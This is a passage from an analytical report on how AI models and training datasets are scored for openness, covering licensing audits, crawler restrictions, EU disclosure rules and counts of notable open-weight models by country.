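gpt-oss-120b may not qualify even for Class III. OpenAI released the weights under Apache 2.0 with a model card and test results, but Class III also requires a data card, and OpenAI described its data only in general terms. The specification also requires the final optimizer state "when applicable", and developers rarely publish it. An assessor who insisted on either requirement would not assign gpt-oss-120b any class.

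The European Open Source AI Index places Llama 3.1 about 30 positions below gpt-oss, while Artificial Analysis' rules put the two almost level. This difference is partly due to Meta's custom licence. The index's *Llama 3.1* entry cites it as a problem under both weights criteria and under licences, so the same terms count against the model three times.

The assessors also disagree about how much Meta discloses about its training data. According to the European entry, the data is "nowhere disclosed or documented" beyond a statement that it came from the web. Artificial Analysis gave Llama 3.3 70B a point for partial detail about its data sources. Without the same point, Llama 3.1 405B would score about six lower and rank below gpt-oss-120b in all three schemes.

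### How weighting changes the order

The same component scores can produce different totals, depending on how much each component counts. Taking the lowest value in each range, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.1 405B both have 7 points out of 18. A company that wants to sell a product might count the licence on the weights twice, which would give gpt-oss-120b 10 points and Llama 3.1 405B 8. A researcher who studies training data might instead count access to the data twice, which would give Llama 3.1 405B 8 points and gpt-oss-120b 7.

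Some rankings survive any such change. Olmo 3 scores at least as high as each of the other three on every component, so no choice of positive weightings can put another model above it. Nemotron's lead over gpt-oss-120b is also fairly secure. Nemotron has 5 points for its weights and 7 for data and method, while gpt-oss-120b has 6 for its weights and between 1 and 3 for the rest. If the points for weights count *w* times as much as the others, gpt-oss-120b overtakes Nemotron only when

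6*w* + 3 > 5*w* + 7, so *w* > 4,

and that is with the generous scores. With the strict scores, *w* must exceed 6. The Model Openness Framework nevertheless reverses this order because it treats an open licence as a condition, and no number of points for data can make up for a licence that fails it.

Counting every component equally is still a way of weighting them. Half of the European index's 12 criteria concern documentation, and one requires a peer-reviewed paper, so equal weighting favors developers who publish the way academics do. Artificial Analysis' formula gives a third of the points each to model weights, data and method, and none to peer review.

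Batlle-Roca and colleagues asked 110 people, mainly researchers on music and computing, to rate the relevance of each openness criterion from 1 to 5. Source code, training data and model weights each had a median of 5, so they count twice in the music index. A package and an API had the lowest medians, at 3, which supports the European index's later decision to drop them. But most respondents were male academics in Europe and North America, and musicians might have cared more about a version they could use without programming. The team uses its total only to order the models in a table and does not want anyone to reduce openness to one number.

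Kalra (2025) makes the same argument about the European index in *Weighting Openness Criteria Across Different AI Domains*. A lawyer and a security expert need different things from a release, so using the same weights for everyone can mislead both.

### Classes instead of sums

Adding up scores lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, which is odd when a user needs both. If a model's licence forbids a company from selling products built on it, an excellent description of the training method doesn't make up for that. A model with unrestricted weights and little else could also get the same score of 50 as one with good data and a licence that bans commercial use.

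A class tells the user which parts of a model are present. With a Class II model, a bank can expect to find the evaluation code and data, and can rerun the tests that the developer reported. In *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents*, Lin, He and colleagues (2025) present a leaderboard of finance models that institutions can filter by class. The filter is meant to keep a high test score from distracting them from a missing component or an unsuitable licence.

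Classes also suit funding rules, because officials can apply them without deciding how to weigh documentation against data. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) recommends that the EU fund only systems that meet the Open Source AI Definition, and that it use the Model Openness Framework to reward those that go further. Stinckwich and colleagues also recommend the framework as the reference standard for certifying AI systems as digital public goods.

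Classes leave out a lot of information. Nvidia published a very large dataset with Nemotron Nano 9B v2 and Meta published none with Llama 3.1 405B, yet neither model gets a class. The classes therefore give a developer that cannot fix its licence no incentive to release data. The order of the classes is also a matter of judgement. A release with all the training data but no evaluation code could not rise above Class III, although many researchers would prefer it to a Class II model without data.

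For most decisions, a list of components with their licences is more useful than an openness class or a total score, because users can set minimum requirements for the components they need and ignore the rest. Total scores are more useful for tracking broad trends across many models, provided the publisher also shows the component scores, as Artificial Analysis does.

### When people cannot use what a developer publishes

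All three schemes assess what the developer releases. None of them takes account of whether anyone has the money, hardware or skills to use it. Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, build an objection on this, using a distinction from an earlier paper by Paris, Moon and Guo, also from 2025. People use "openness" for three things:

- properties of the release, such as available weights and a permissive licence;
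- the actions that these should make possible, such as modifying the model;
- the effects that people hope for, such as autonomy and transparency.

They argue that a model's properties do not guarantee that people can take particular actions with it, and that those actions do not guarantee particular effects. A licence may allow everyone to modify a model, but most people still cannot do so if fine-tuning takes too much computing power. Chip prices and chip export rules, which the developer does not control, affect who can modify it.

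Paris and Rismani illustrate the second gap with an invented example. An organisation trains a language model for a dialect that a small community speaks, and releases the weights, code, data and documentation under permissive licences. It hopes that local schools and developers will adapt the model and become less dependent on outsiders. But they might not know they are allowed to change it, or they might adapt it but lack the staff to maintain it, and still need the organisation's help years later. Someone else may own the training data and stop publishing new versions. This release could reach Class I without giving the community any more autonomy.

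A broader version of the argument had appeared in 2023 in *Open (For Business)*, by David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. They argued that a few large companies control much of the computing power, data and software needed to build and run AI at scale, so releasing a model does little to spread power. A release can even help those companies, because they rent out the hardware and benefit when outsiders improve the companies' software.

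The argument about hardware is strongest for the largest models. At 16 bits per weight, Nemotron Nano 9B v2 needs about 18 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a single high-end graphics card, while Llama 3.1 405B needs about 810. None of the three schemes counts memory requirements, so if Nvidia released a model 45 times larger with the same documents and licence, it would get the same scores, although far fewer people could run it.

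One reply is that quantization and low-rank adaptation reduce the memory people need. These methods help a university with a few servers more than a school with none, and they don't help anyone train a large model from scratch.

People without hardware can also rent it or pay a host to run the model. Widder and his co-authors could answer that this is the dependence they describe, since the money still goes to large cloud companies. But the dependence is weaker than with a closed model. If several companies host an open-weight model, customers can switch between them and keep the same model, including any changes they have made to it. If the developer of a closed model raises its price or withdraws it, customers have to accept the change or start again with another model.

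The objection also does not show that the scores are wrong about what they measure. A developer can decide whether to publish its training code but not what a chip costs. If a score included the cost of hardware, it would rise whenever chips became cheaper, even if the developer had released nothing new. It would also differ between users, because a bank may easily run a model that a village school cannot afford to run. Paris and Rismani accept this variation between users and want assessors to judge each release for its intended audience. This would suit a funder with a particular community in mind, but it could not produce a general ranking, and they offer no scoring procedure.

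The objection does mean that a high score isn't evidence that a release has spread power or made people independent. Claims about those effects need evidence about the users as well as the release. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend adopting the Model Openness Framework and, separately, call for a strategy to give public-interest projects the computing power to develop, fine-tune and run models.

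## When a training dataset counts as open, and who publishes datasets

The schemes that grade models for openness can disagree about the same dataset because open data involves four properties, and a dataset can have some of them without the rest:

- Description: the publisher explains where the data came from and how it was processed.
- Availability: anyone can download the data.
- Licence: the publisher permits others to reuse, change and share the data.
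- Rights: the publisher was entitled to give that permission.

*Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) sorts datasets into three tiers. A "replicable" dataset is described well enough for outsiders to build a similar one. An "open-access" dataset can also be downloaded, but its contents may not be openly licensed. An "openly licensed" dataset adds permission to use, change and share everything in it for any purpose.

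Datasets in the top tier have both the licence and the rights to their contents, but many datasets have a permissive licence that covers less than users suppose. In the EU, for example, someone who collects and arranges existing texts can acquire a right in the collection. They can license that right, but they cannot change the terms on a novel in the collection. Training a model on the collection also copies the novel, so a licence on the collection alone is not enough.

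### Five datasets

LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION published in 2022, is a list of 5.85 billion image links with captions. Users have to download the images from the websites that host them. LAION released the list under a permissive licence but had no rights to the images. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that the list included links to more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse, and LAION withdrew it. In August 2024 LAION released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 links removed, so experiments that used the original cannot be repeated exactly with the official version.

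Distributing links also complicates consent. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examines CommonPool, a similar dataset drawn from the web archive Common Crawl. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, a file that lists which pages of a website automatic programs may visit. The study still found 353,000 of these files that name Common Crawl's crawler, and its authors suspect that the owners added the instruction after the archive had copied their pages. Someone who downloads the images today with a different program may be taking them from sites that have since refused Common Crawl.

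The Pile, about 800 gigabytes of text that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, was well documented and easy to download. It included Books3, a collection of pirated books, which its host took down in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. Hugging Face released FineWeb, about 15 trillion tokens of web text, under a licence that requires only attribution. *Dynaword* (2025) cites FineWeb as a dataset whose licence covers the packaging, metadata and annotations but not the text.

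The data behind Olmo 3 has the same limitation. According to Baack and colleagues, many people believe that Dolma, an earlier dataset from the Allen Institute, is openly licensed, because they overlook that its licence does not cover the texts inside. Dolma's successor, used for Olmo 3, also consists largely of web pages and academic PDFs that other people wrote. Although Olmo 3 is a fully open model, its training data would therefore not reach the top tier for datasets.

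EleutherAI and its partners built the Common Pile, released in June 2025, to have all four properties. It contains 8 terabytes of text that is openly licensed or in the public domain (not under copyright). They report that models with 7 billion weights trained on it performed about as well as the first two generations of Llama at that size. This shows that a useful model does not need unlicensed text, but those Llama models were far from the frontier by 2025.

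| Dataset | Described | Downloadable | Licence permits reuse | Publisher held the rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B | Yes | Links and captions only | Yes, for the list | Not for the images |
| The Pile | Yes | Yes at release; original host later removed it | No single licence | Not for many texts |
| FineWeb | Yes | Yes | Yes, with credit | Not for the web text |
| Olmo 3's data | Yes | Yes | Yes, with credit | Not for most texts |
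| Common Pile | Yes | Yes | Yes; terms vary by source | Intended for everything, though errors are possible |

Errors are possible because licence information on the web is unreliable. A program can easily find a Creative Commons licence on a page, but it cannot determine whether the licence covers the article or only a photograph in it. The New York Public Library estimates that about 480,000 books published between 1929 and 1989 are in the public domain because nobody renewed their copyright, but no one has worked out which ones. Google has scanned many public-domain books but does not allow unrestricted bulk downloads of them.

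### How often licences are missing or wrong

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, has measured how often the licence listed for a dataset is accurate. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, examined 44 popular collections containing 1,858 text datasets for fine-tuning. Annotators looked for a licence that each dataset's creators had given to the data itself, then compared it with the licence listed on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code.

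The three sites showed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. The annotators reduced that share to about 30% by tracing each dataset back to its authors. The licences the sites did show were often wrong. Hugging Face listed 462 datasets as available for commercial use, but the annotators confirmed only 176. They found a non-commercial or academic restriction on 122 and no licence from the authors for the other 164. Contributors had often mistaken the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

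In its headline figures, the study rates Hugging Face as too permissive about the licences of 27% of datasets, compared with 29% for GitHub and 16% for Papers with Code. These are shares of all 1,858 datasets, and they include restricted datasets for which the site showed no licence. The audit also treats OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence. Those terms forbid using the output of OpenAI's models to build competing models, but they may not bind someone who only downloads text that another person generated, so some of the restrictions are open to dispute.

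A second audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), covered 3,916 datasets and also checked the terms of the websites and models they came from. Only 21% of the text, measured in tokens, was in datasets with a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% was in datasets with at least one source that restricted commercial use, often because a model from OpenAI or another company with similar terms had generated some of the text.

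That second figure overstates the problem for anyone willing to filter out restricted sources, since one such source is enough to count a whole dataset as restricted. It also covers fine-tuning data, not the much larger datasets used for pretraining. The results for speech and video are easier to interpret because about 70% of the hours in each came from YouTube. YouTube's terms forbid outsiders to crawl the site, even when the uploader chose a permissive licence. Longpre and colleagues leave open whether courts would enforce such terms.

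### How fast websites restricted crawlers

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, measured how website owners responded to AI companies. They selected the 2,000 web domains that supplied the most text to each of three datasets built from Common Crawl (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma), which gave 3,950 distinct domains. They added a random sample of 10,000 domains that appear in all three datasets. They then used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to collect monthly copies of each domain's robots.txt and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

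A domain counted as restricted if its robots.txt completely barred at least one of a set of crawlers run by AI developers and web archives. Restricted domains supplied about 1% of the text in the three datasets in mid-2023 and 5% to 7% by April 2024. Among the largest domains, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. It rose most among news sites, from 3% to nearly 45%. The rise began just after OpenAI and Google announced names for their AI crawlers, which let site owners block them by name.

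Among the largest domains in C4, sites that barred OpenAI's crawlers supplied 25.9% of the text, compared with 13.3% for sites that barred Common Crawl and 4.1% for those that barred Meta. The Common Crawl figure matters most for open datasets because their publishers usually start from Common Crawl's archive rather than crawl the web themselves.

These restrictions don't affect datasets that people have already downloaded, but new datasets will contain fewer recent news articles if their publishers comply. Compliance is voluntary, since robots.txt is not legally enforceable, and a site's terms of service may differ from its robots.txt. The measurements end in April 2024, and the paper forecasts that a further 2% to 4% of the text would become fully restricted within a year.

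### Fewer downloads go to models with public training data

Model developers have also become less open about data, at least for the most downloaded models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records to identify the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks from June 2020 to August 2025. This gave them 2,875 different models, which accounted for about half of all downloads. Annotators then checked whether the developers had named their training datasets and whether the public could get them.

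| Share of downloads | 2022 or earlier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Data not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

The percentages are shares of downloads, not of developers, so the drop from 79.3% doesn't mean that any particular developer changed its policy. Before 2023, people mostly downloaded small models that classify or search text, such as Google's BERT. By 2025, large generative models made up more of the downloads, and their developers have more to lose from disclosing their training data.

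The treatment of derivatives also affects the result. Annotators considered only the data used to make the derivative, so a compressed copy of BERT whose maker names no data counts as "not disclosed", even though BERT's own data counts as public. Compressed models' share of downloads grew from almost zero to 12.2% in 2025. Even if all of them were misclassified this way, correcting them would raise the 2025 figure only to 52%. Correcting other derivatives could raise it further, but some corrections would lower it, because a fine-tuned model with public fine-tuning data counts as "available" even if its base model's data is secret. The decline is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

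### The EU's summary of training content

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format for the summary that the EU AI Act requires even from developers of open models. The Commission calls it a "common minimal baseline".

Developers must name the large public datasets they used and say whether they used commercially licensed data, data from their own users, or text generated by other models. For text crawled from the web, they must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers must also describe how they respected copyright holders' refusals and removed illegal content.

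The template does not require developers to provide the data itself, the code that processed it, or a list of individual works. They also do not have to name the companies that licensed data to them or give the exact proportions of the mix. They report the amount of data in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Olmo 3's mix of about 6 trillion tokens falls into the same band as a mix of 2 billion.

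A newspaper can probably use such a summary to find out whether a developer crawled its site, but a photographer with a small website probably cannot, because the site is unlikely to be in the top 10%. A researcher could not rebuild the dataset from the summary, so a developer can comply without reaching even the "replicable" tier. The omissions are partly deliberate, since the Act also aims to protect trade secrets. The summary still gives outsiders more information than many developers of open-weight models now provide.

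### Who publishes datasets

Much of the best-known open text for pretraining comes from a few organisations in the United States and Europe, including the Allen Institute, EleutherAI, Nvidia, Hugging Face and the French company Pleias. Pleias publishes Common Corpus, another dataset in the top tier. Mahari and colleagues found that the Allen Institute was involved in 12.3% of fine-tuning datasets, the University of Washington in 8.9% and Facebook AI Research in 8.4%. Academic institutions helped make 69% of the datasets.

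In the audit of text, speech and video a year later, academic institutions accounted for 16% of text releases, 47% of speech releases and 71% of video releases. The fall for text may not reflect a trend, because the later audit covered twice as many text datasets, gave priority to recent ones on Hugging Face, and appears to have calculated the shares differently.

That audit covered 659 organisations headquartered in 67 countries. North American and European organisations supplied 93% of the text, 61% of the speech and 60% of the video. African and South American organisations supplied less than 0.2% of each. Longpre and colleagues measure the concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every country contributes equally and approaches 1 if a single country contributes everything. It was 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video. These values had not changed significantly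 since 2013, although the number of countries kept rising.

One large dataset can change a region's share considerably. Asian organisations supplied 39% of the speech data, mostly because of YODAS, a collection of YouTube audio. A publisher's location may also differ from where its data originated. RefinedWeb counts towards the United Arab Emirates because an institute in Abu Dhabi published it, but the text came from an American archive of web pages from all over the world.

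*AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent figures. It used software to find 13,462 records of new datasets in papers from the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for language technology. It assigned countries to these records based on the authors' institutions, and 96.9% of the assignments were correct in a check of 100 records.

Nwatu and colleagues' figure of 21.3% for the United States is its share of pairings between a producing country and a country the data describes, not its share of all datasets. It covers only the 2,396 records that state both, and a dataset about ten countries by a team from two counts 20 times. On the same basis, China's share is 6.8% and India's is 3.6%. The atlas underrepresents datasets that appeared only on Hugging Face or GitHub, so it probably leaves out many by companies. Nwatu and colleagues caution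 against using it to rank countries.

The atlas is better evidence about who makes the datasets about each country. American institutions helped make 60% of the datasets about the United States, Chinese institutions 75% of those about China, and Egyptian institutions 11% of those about Egypt. For 39 of the 62 countries with enough records, foreign institutions working without a local partner made most of the datasets about the country.

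Datasets on Hugging Face, where people find many of those in current use, are hard to count by country. The OECD's method note *Hugging Face* lists the information that the OECD retrieves for each dataset, which includes author, language and number of downloads but not country. Language is a poor substitute for country, because a Chinese company may well publish in English. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that English made up 57.4% of the volume of datasets on the site in November 2025 and Chinese 1.0%, but these figures do not show that China publishes little. The available counts support the claim that North America and Europe publish most of the open text, but not a precise ranking of countries today.

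### Reasons for withholding data

Fear of copyright lawsuits is a common reason that companies and public-interest groups disclose less about their training data. Meta's paper on the first Llama model named Books3 as a source, and authors who later sued the company cited that disclosure. But copyright is a better reason to withhold copies of the data than to withhold a description of it, since naming a book does not infringe its copyright. Hiding the list mainly makes it harder for copyright holders to discover a use they might challenge.

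Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold the data itself. Web text contains names, addresses and medical details, and filters miss some of them. Much of this is already public, but a dataset gathers it in one searchable place and preserves it after the original page is gone. Publishers can remove a person's data on request, and Baack and colleagues recommend planning for such requests, but publishers cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Each removal also makes the current version differ from the one used to train the model.

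LAION's list helped people find illegal images, which is a good reason to check data before release. But the Stanford researchers could find the links to those images because the list was public. For dangerous technical material, such as detailed virology, outside scrutiny is less valuable relative to the risk. A developer who filters such text out of training data as a safeguard would gain little by publishing it separately.

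Developers withhold datasets partly for reasons they rarely state, and the main one is probably competition. Selecting and mixing data takes many expensive experiments, and a rival with the finished dataset could skip them. A rival would gain most from examples that a company paid experts to write, and least from raw web text, which anyone can get from Common Crawl. Small developers and universities benefit most when others publish, because they can least afford to repeat the work. A company that wants to protect its methods could still name its sources without revealing how it filtered and combined them.

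## Counting notable releases by country

Rankings of countries by datasets or models change with the method of counting. Anyone who counts important open models by country has to decide which models are important, which are open, and which country each one belongs to. Either the United States or China can come first, depending on those decisions.

Many counts rely on a database by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The database covers models from 1950 onwards, and Epoch AI's staff mark some of them as notable. *Records*, the guide to the database's fields, gives 1,128 notable models out of 3,731.

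### Which models Epoch AI calls notable

To enter the database at all, a model must learn from data, its developers must actually have trained it, and reliable documentation must exist. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* then lists six ways for a model to qualify as notable:

- Citations: researchers have cited it more than 5,000 times.
- Cost: training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater.
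- Use: it has more than a million monthly users.
- Performance: it was the best existing model for a task of genuine interest, usually according to a recognised benchmark (a standard test).
- History: it marked a significant advance in AI, even if other methods performed better at the time.
- Staff judgement: Epoch's staff consider it just as notable for another reason, such as unusually good performance for its cost.

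Citations take time to accumulate, so a count of last year's models depends mainly on the other criteria. The cost criterion also becomes harder to meet as frontier spending rises, because the 1% rule replaces the $1 million minimum once a model has cost more than $100 million.

Several leading open-weight models of 2025 may fall just below the cost cutoff. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's closed model Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and 1% of that is 5 × 10²⁴. Its estimates for the open-weight models are 4.9 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120b, 4.8 × 10²⁴ for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.2. The comparison is rough, because cost is not exactly proportional to the number of operations and Epoch labels the Grok 4 figure speculative, meaning it could be wrong by a factor of 30. These models can also qualify in other ways, but a developer that trains a good model cheaply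 is more likely to need a benchmark record or the staff's judgement to get on the list.

Epoch finds models through an automated weekly search, news coverage, benchmarks and suggestions from contributors. Staff usually add the most prominent releases within days, but others can take months. The criteria have also changed. An earlier version, in Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, required only 1,000 citations, and the database's summary page still gives that number. Counts made in different years may therefore differ even when they cover the same period.

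Totals also depend on what counts as one model. When a developer releases several sizes, Epoch prefers the version that took the most computation to train and adds others only if they are notable themselves. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, a study of how widely people use open language models, count 66 models in Alibaba's complete Qwen 3 family. A count of everything Alibaba uploaded would include all 66, but Epoch lists only 11 notable Alibaba models for all of 2025.

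### How Epoch AI records openness

Epoch sorts models by what the public can do with them:

| Category | Access |
|---|---|
| Open weights (unrestricted) | Anyone can download the weights and use them freely |
| Open weights (restricted use) | Anyone can download the weights, but the licence limits some uses |
| Open weights (non-commercial) | Anyone can download the weights, but not for commercial use |
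| API access | Programs can query the model; there may also be a website or app |
| Hosted access (no API) | People can use the model only through a website or app |
| Unreleased | The public has no access |

A model in any of the first three rows is open-weight. A count of models that any business can build on might include only the first row. That would exclude Kimi K3, whose licence requires some companies to make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

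People assign these labels by hand, and borderline licences are hard to classify consistently. Epoch AI lists Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted but the later K2.5 and K2.6 as unrestricted, although their licences appear very similar. This inconsistency would change a count of unrestricted models, but not a count of all open-weight models.

The database has a separate field for training code but no equivalent label for training data, so the access categories cannot identify fully open models.

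### The AI Index totals

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), used a copy of Epoch's list from 12 February 2026. It counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. Companies working without academic partners produced 87 of the 95 models counted worldwide.

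Of those 95 models, 45 were available only through an API. Unrestricted open weights were the next most common type of release. Developers withheld the training code for 80 models and published it under an open-source licence for 4. The Open Source AI Definition requires the complete training code, so very few notable models of 2025 could meet it.

Stanford HAI also found that the number of notable models fell in every major region from 2024 to 2025. Part of this fall may be temporary, because Stanford's copy of the list dates from only six weeks after the end of 2025, and Epoch can take months to add less prominent models.

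The country totals include both open and closed models. They are reasonable evidence that American organisations develop more notable models than Chinese ones, but they don't show which country publishes more weights.

### Counting only open-weight models

The AI Index reports access types for the whole list, not by country, but its totals for individual organisations allow a rough estimate for each country.

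OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025, Anthropic released 7 and xAI released 5. Of these 31 models, probably only OpenAI's two gpt-oss models were open-weight. If so, at least 29 of the 50 American models were closed.

The true number is likely to be lower, because Google accounts for another 12 models. Its main Gemini models are available only through an API, and most of its open-weight language models belong to the smaller Gemma family. The other American organisations on the AI Index's list are Meta and the University of Illinois with 3 models each, Nvidia with 2 and the Allen Institute with 1. If all nine of these models were open-weight, along with both sizes of gpt-oss and four of Google's models, the United States would have 15 open-weight models.

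China would have more if at least 16 of its 30 models were open-weight. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, which publish the weights of most of their models, had 12. If all 12 were open-weight, China would need only four more from other developers, including Alibaba, which had 11. Some Chinese models were closed, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and ByteDance doesn't release the weights of many of its best models. But The Decoder reports that nearly all leading Chinese models are open, while American frontier models remain closed.

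| Notable models of 2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| All models, AI Index | 50 | 30 |
| Open-weight models, estimate | About 10 to 15 | Probably more than 15 |

China therefore probably published more open-weight notable models than the United States in 2025, despite having fewer notable models overall. This estimate depends on how many of Google's and Alibaba's models were open. Readers can get an exact figure by filtering the notable models file in Epoch AI's *Downloads* by country and access.

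South Korea's position depends more on the definition of "open". LG AI Research was involved in four of South Korea's five notable models in 2025, and it has often released its EXAONE models under licences that forbid commercial use. South Korea could easily come third if all open-weight models are counted, but have almost none if only unrestricted ones are.

### Other thresholds of importance

Notability involves a good deal of judgement, so a simpler threshold is a useful check. Epoch AI also tracks "large-scale" models, which took more than 10²³ operations to train. It attributes over half of the known ones to the United States and a quarter to China. The European Union has 45 and the United Kingdom 42.

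Between the start of 2025 and early September, the United States gained about 103 large-scale models and China about 61. That ratio, about five to three, is almost exactly the same as for notable models. Selecting models by a fixed computation threshold instead of Epoch's judgement therefore hardly changes the comparison, whereas excluding closed models probably reverses it. The agreement between the two counts is weaker evidence than it seems because both come from the same database, and the staff may have missed the same models in both.

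The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, publishes data that it collects automatically from Hugging Face. It sets no threshold for inclusion, so an abandoned student project counts the same as DeepSeek-R1. The OECD's *Hugging Face Methodological note* acknowledges that the data may count the same model more than once. Someone can download a model, fine-tune it and upload the result under a new identification number, and the OECD cannot tell which models are derived from others.

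The OECD records each model's task and size but, as with datasets, not its country, so counting models by country requires finding out where each uploader is based. The data is better for showing how much people upload and for what tasks. It is poor evidence of which countries develop important models, because a country whose programmers upload many slightly different versions of Qwen would rank above one that trained a single excellent model.

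The OECD's *AI Openness* (2025) uses a second source, an experimental database of models that cloud companies sell access to. A model counts if at least one company offers it through an API. This is a modest test of importance, since hosting costs money and companies have little reason to offer a model nobody wants. The database also leaves out fine-tuned versions by other developers, which removes most of the duplicates that affect the Hugging Face data.

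About 55% of the models in this database were open-weight in April 2025. The United States had developed the most open-weight models, followed by China and France. These results are consistent with the estimate for notable models, because the OECD counted every model then on sale, including older ones, and stopped counting before many of China's important releases of 2025. The OECD also warns that it may miss some Chinese companies because access to Chinese websites is restricted.

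The OECD partly infers which models are open from how they are sold. If a cloud company sells another developer's model and the two have no known partnership, the OECD counts the model as open-weight. This rule works for DeepSeek-R1 on Microsoft's cloud but would misclassify Anthropic's closed models on Amazon's. The OECD checks such cases by hand.

### Which country a model belongs to

The AI Index assigns a model to a country if at least one author of the paper that introduced it works for an institution there. If a model has authors in two countries, both countries get full credit. Stanford HAI warns that this can lead to double counting.

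Double counting probably had a small effect in 2025. The totals for the seven places in the AI Index's chart add up to 89, out of 95 models. If many models had been counted twice, an equally large number would have to come from countries outside the chart or have no known country. Researchers can avoid double counting by splitting the credit, so that a model made by an American and a Chinese institution adds half a model to each country's total. Equal shares would still be rather arbitrary when one institution did most of the work.

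Country totals depend partly on which places are counted separately. The AI Index lists Hong Kong apart from China, which would otherwise have up to 31 models.

Large companies cause bigger problems for country counts. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is in California. Epoch AI assigns Google DeepMind's models to the United States alone in its comparison of open and closed models, but assigns some of them to both the United States and the United Kingdom in a comparison of American and Chinese models. The AI Index counted 12 notable models from Google in 2025, including DeepMind's, and one from the United Kingdom. If all 12 came from DeepMind and counted as British too, the United Kingdom would have up to 13 and overtake South Korea.

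Other counts use headquarters instead of authors. For a study of computing power, Epoch AI classed a model as developed in China if at least one of the organisations behind it had its headquarters there. A model built by Microsoft researchers in Beijing would count as American under this rule, but a count based on authors could class it as Chinese, or as both if colleagues in Seattle helped.

Lambert and Brand also use headquarters, and call this an imperfect proxy because it says nothing about the nationality of the people who did the work. They place 9 developers in the United States, 13 in China and 2 in Europe. At least two of these placements are doubtful:

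- They list AI21 Labs as American, but its headquarters are in Tel Aviv. Their scheme has only three regions, so it has no place for an Israeli company.
- They list Hugging Face as European. Its founders are French and it has a large office in Paris, but it is usually described as a New York company.

Moving both would still leave the United States with 9 developers, since it would lose one and gain one. Europe would have only the French company Mistral AI. Neither change would affect the comparison between the United States and China, but a report on Europe's position should not rely on this classification.

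### A Chinese model fine-tuned in Europe

Assigning a model to a country by headquarters or by authors credits the organisation that released it, which may not have done most of the training. If a Berlin company fine-tunes a Qwen model on German legal texts and publishes the new weights, the model counts as German under both methods, although nearly all of its abilities come from Alibaba's training run in China.

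The existing methods treat this model in different ways:

| Method | Treatment of the Berlin model |
|---|---|
| AI Index | A German model, if Epoch considers it notable |
| Lambert and Brand | A derivative of a Chinese model |
| OECD, Hugging Face data | A separate model with no country |
| OECD, cloud database | Left out |

Epoch AI's database has one field for the organisation's country and another for the base model, so a researcher could count the Berlin model as German and still record that it started from a Chinese one. Epoch has filled in the base model for 709 entries, or 19% of the database.

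The best treatment depends on the purpose of the count. A German official who wants to know whether local companies can adapt AI to local needs should count the model as German. An official who worries about relying on Chinese developers should count it as Chinese, because the Berlin company might be unable to produce a comparable successor if Alibaba stopped publishing weights. Counting derivatives by their base model also measures how much people use a developer's work, which is different from counting its releases.

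### Developers of capable open-weight models

The number of developers matters as well as the number of models. If one company published most of a country's open-weight models, a change in its policy could end that country's lead. China is less exposed to this risk because several independent developers there publish strong models. Companies can also become more open. According to Stanford HAI, Baidu used to keep its models closed but began to publish the weights of some of its flagship models.

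The table lists the main developers by headquarters location, with a documented open-weight release for each. Developers replace their models quickly, and some, including DeepSeek and Meta, have published newer weights than those listed.

| Developer | Country | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.5 (February 2026) |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
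| Xiaomi | China | MiMo series |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 (2026) |
| Allen Institute for AI | United States | Olmo 3.1 (December 2025) |
| Google | United States | Gemma 4 31B (April 2026) |
| Meta | United States | Llama 4 (April 2025) |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron 3 Super (early 2026) |
| OpenAI | United States | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) |
| Mistral AI | France | Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) |
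| Swiss AI Initiative | Switzerland | Apertus 70B (September 2025) |

These models differ in capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cybersecurity in October 2026. Apertus is much further from the frontier, but it ranks second in the European Open Source AI Index, ahead of every model from the large American and Chinese companies. Ranking by capability would favour China's developers, while requiring training data and code would favour non-profit and academic groups, several of them in Europe and the United States.

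## Counting use by country: downloads, derivatives and queries

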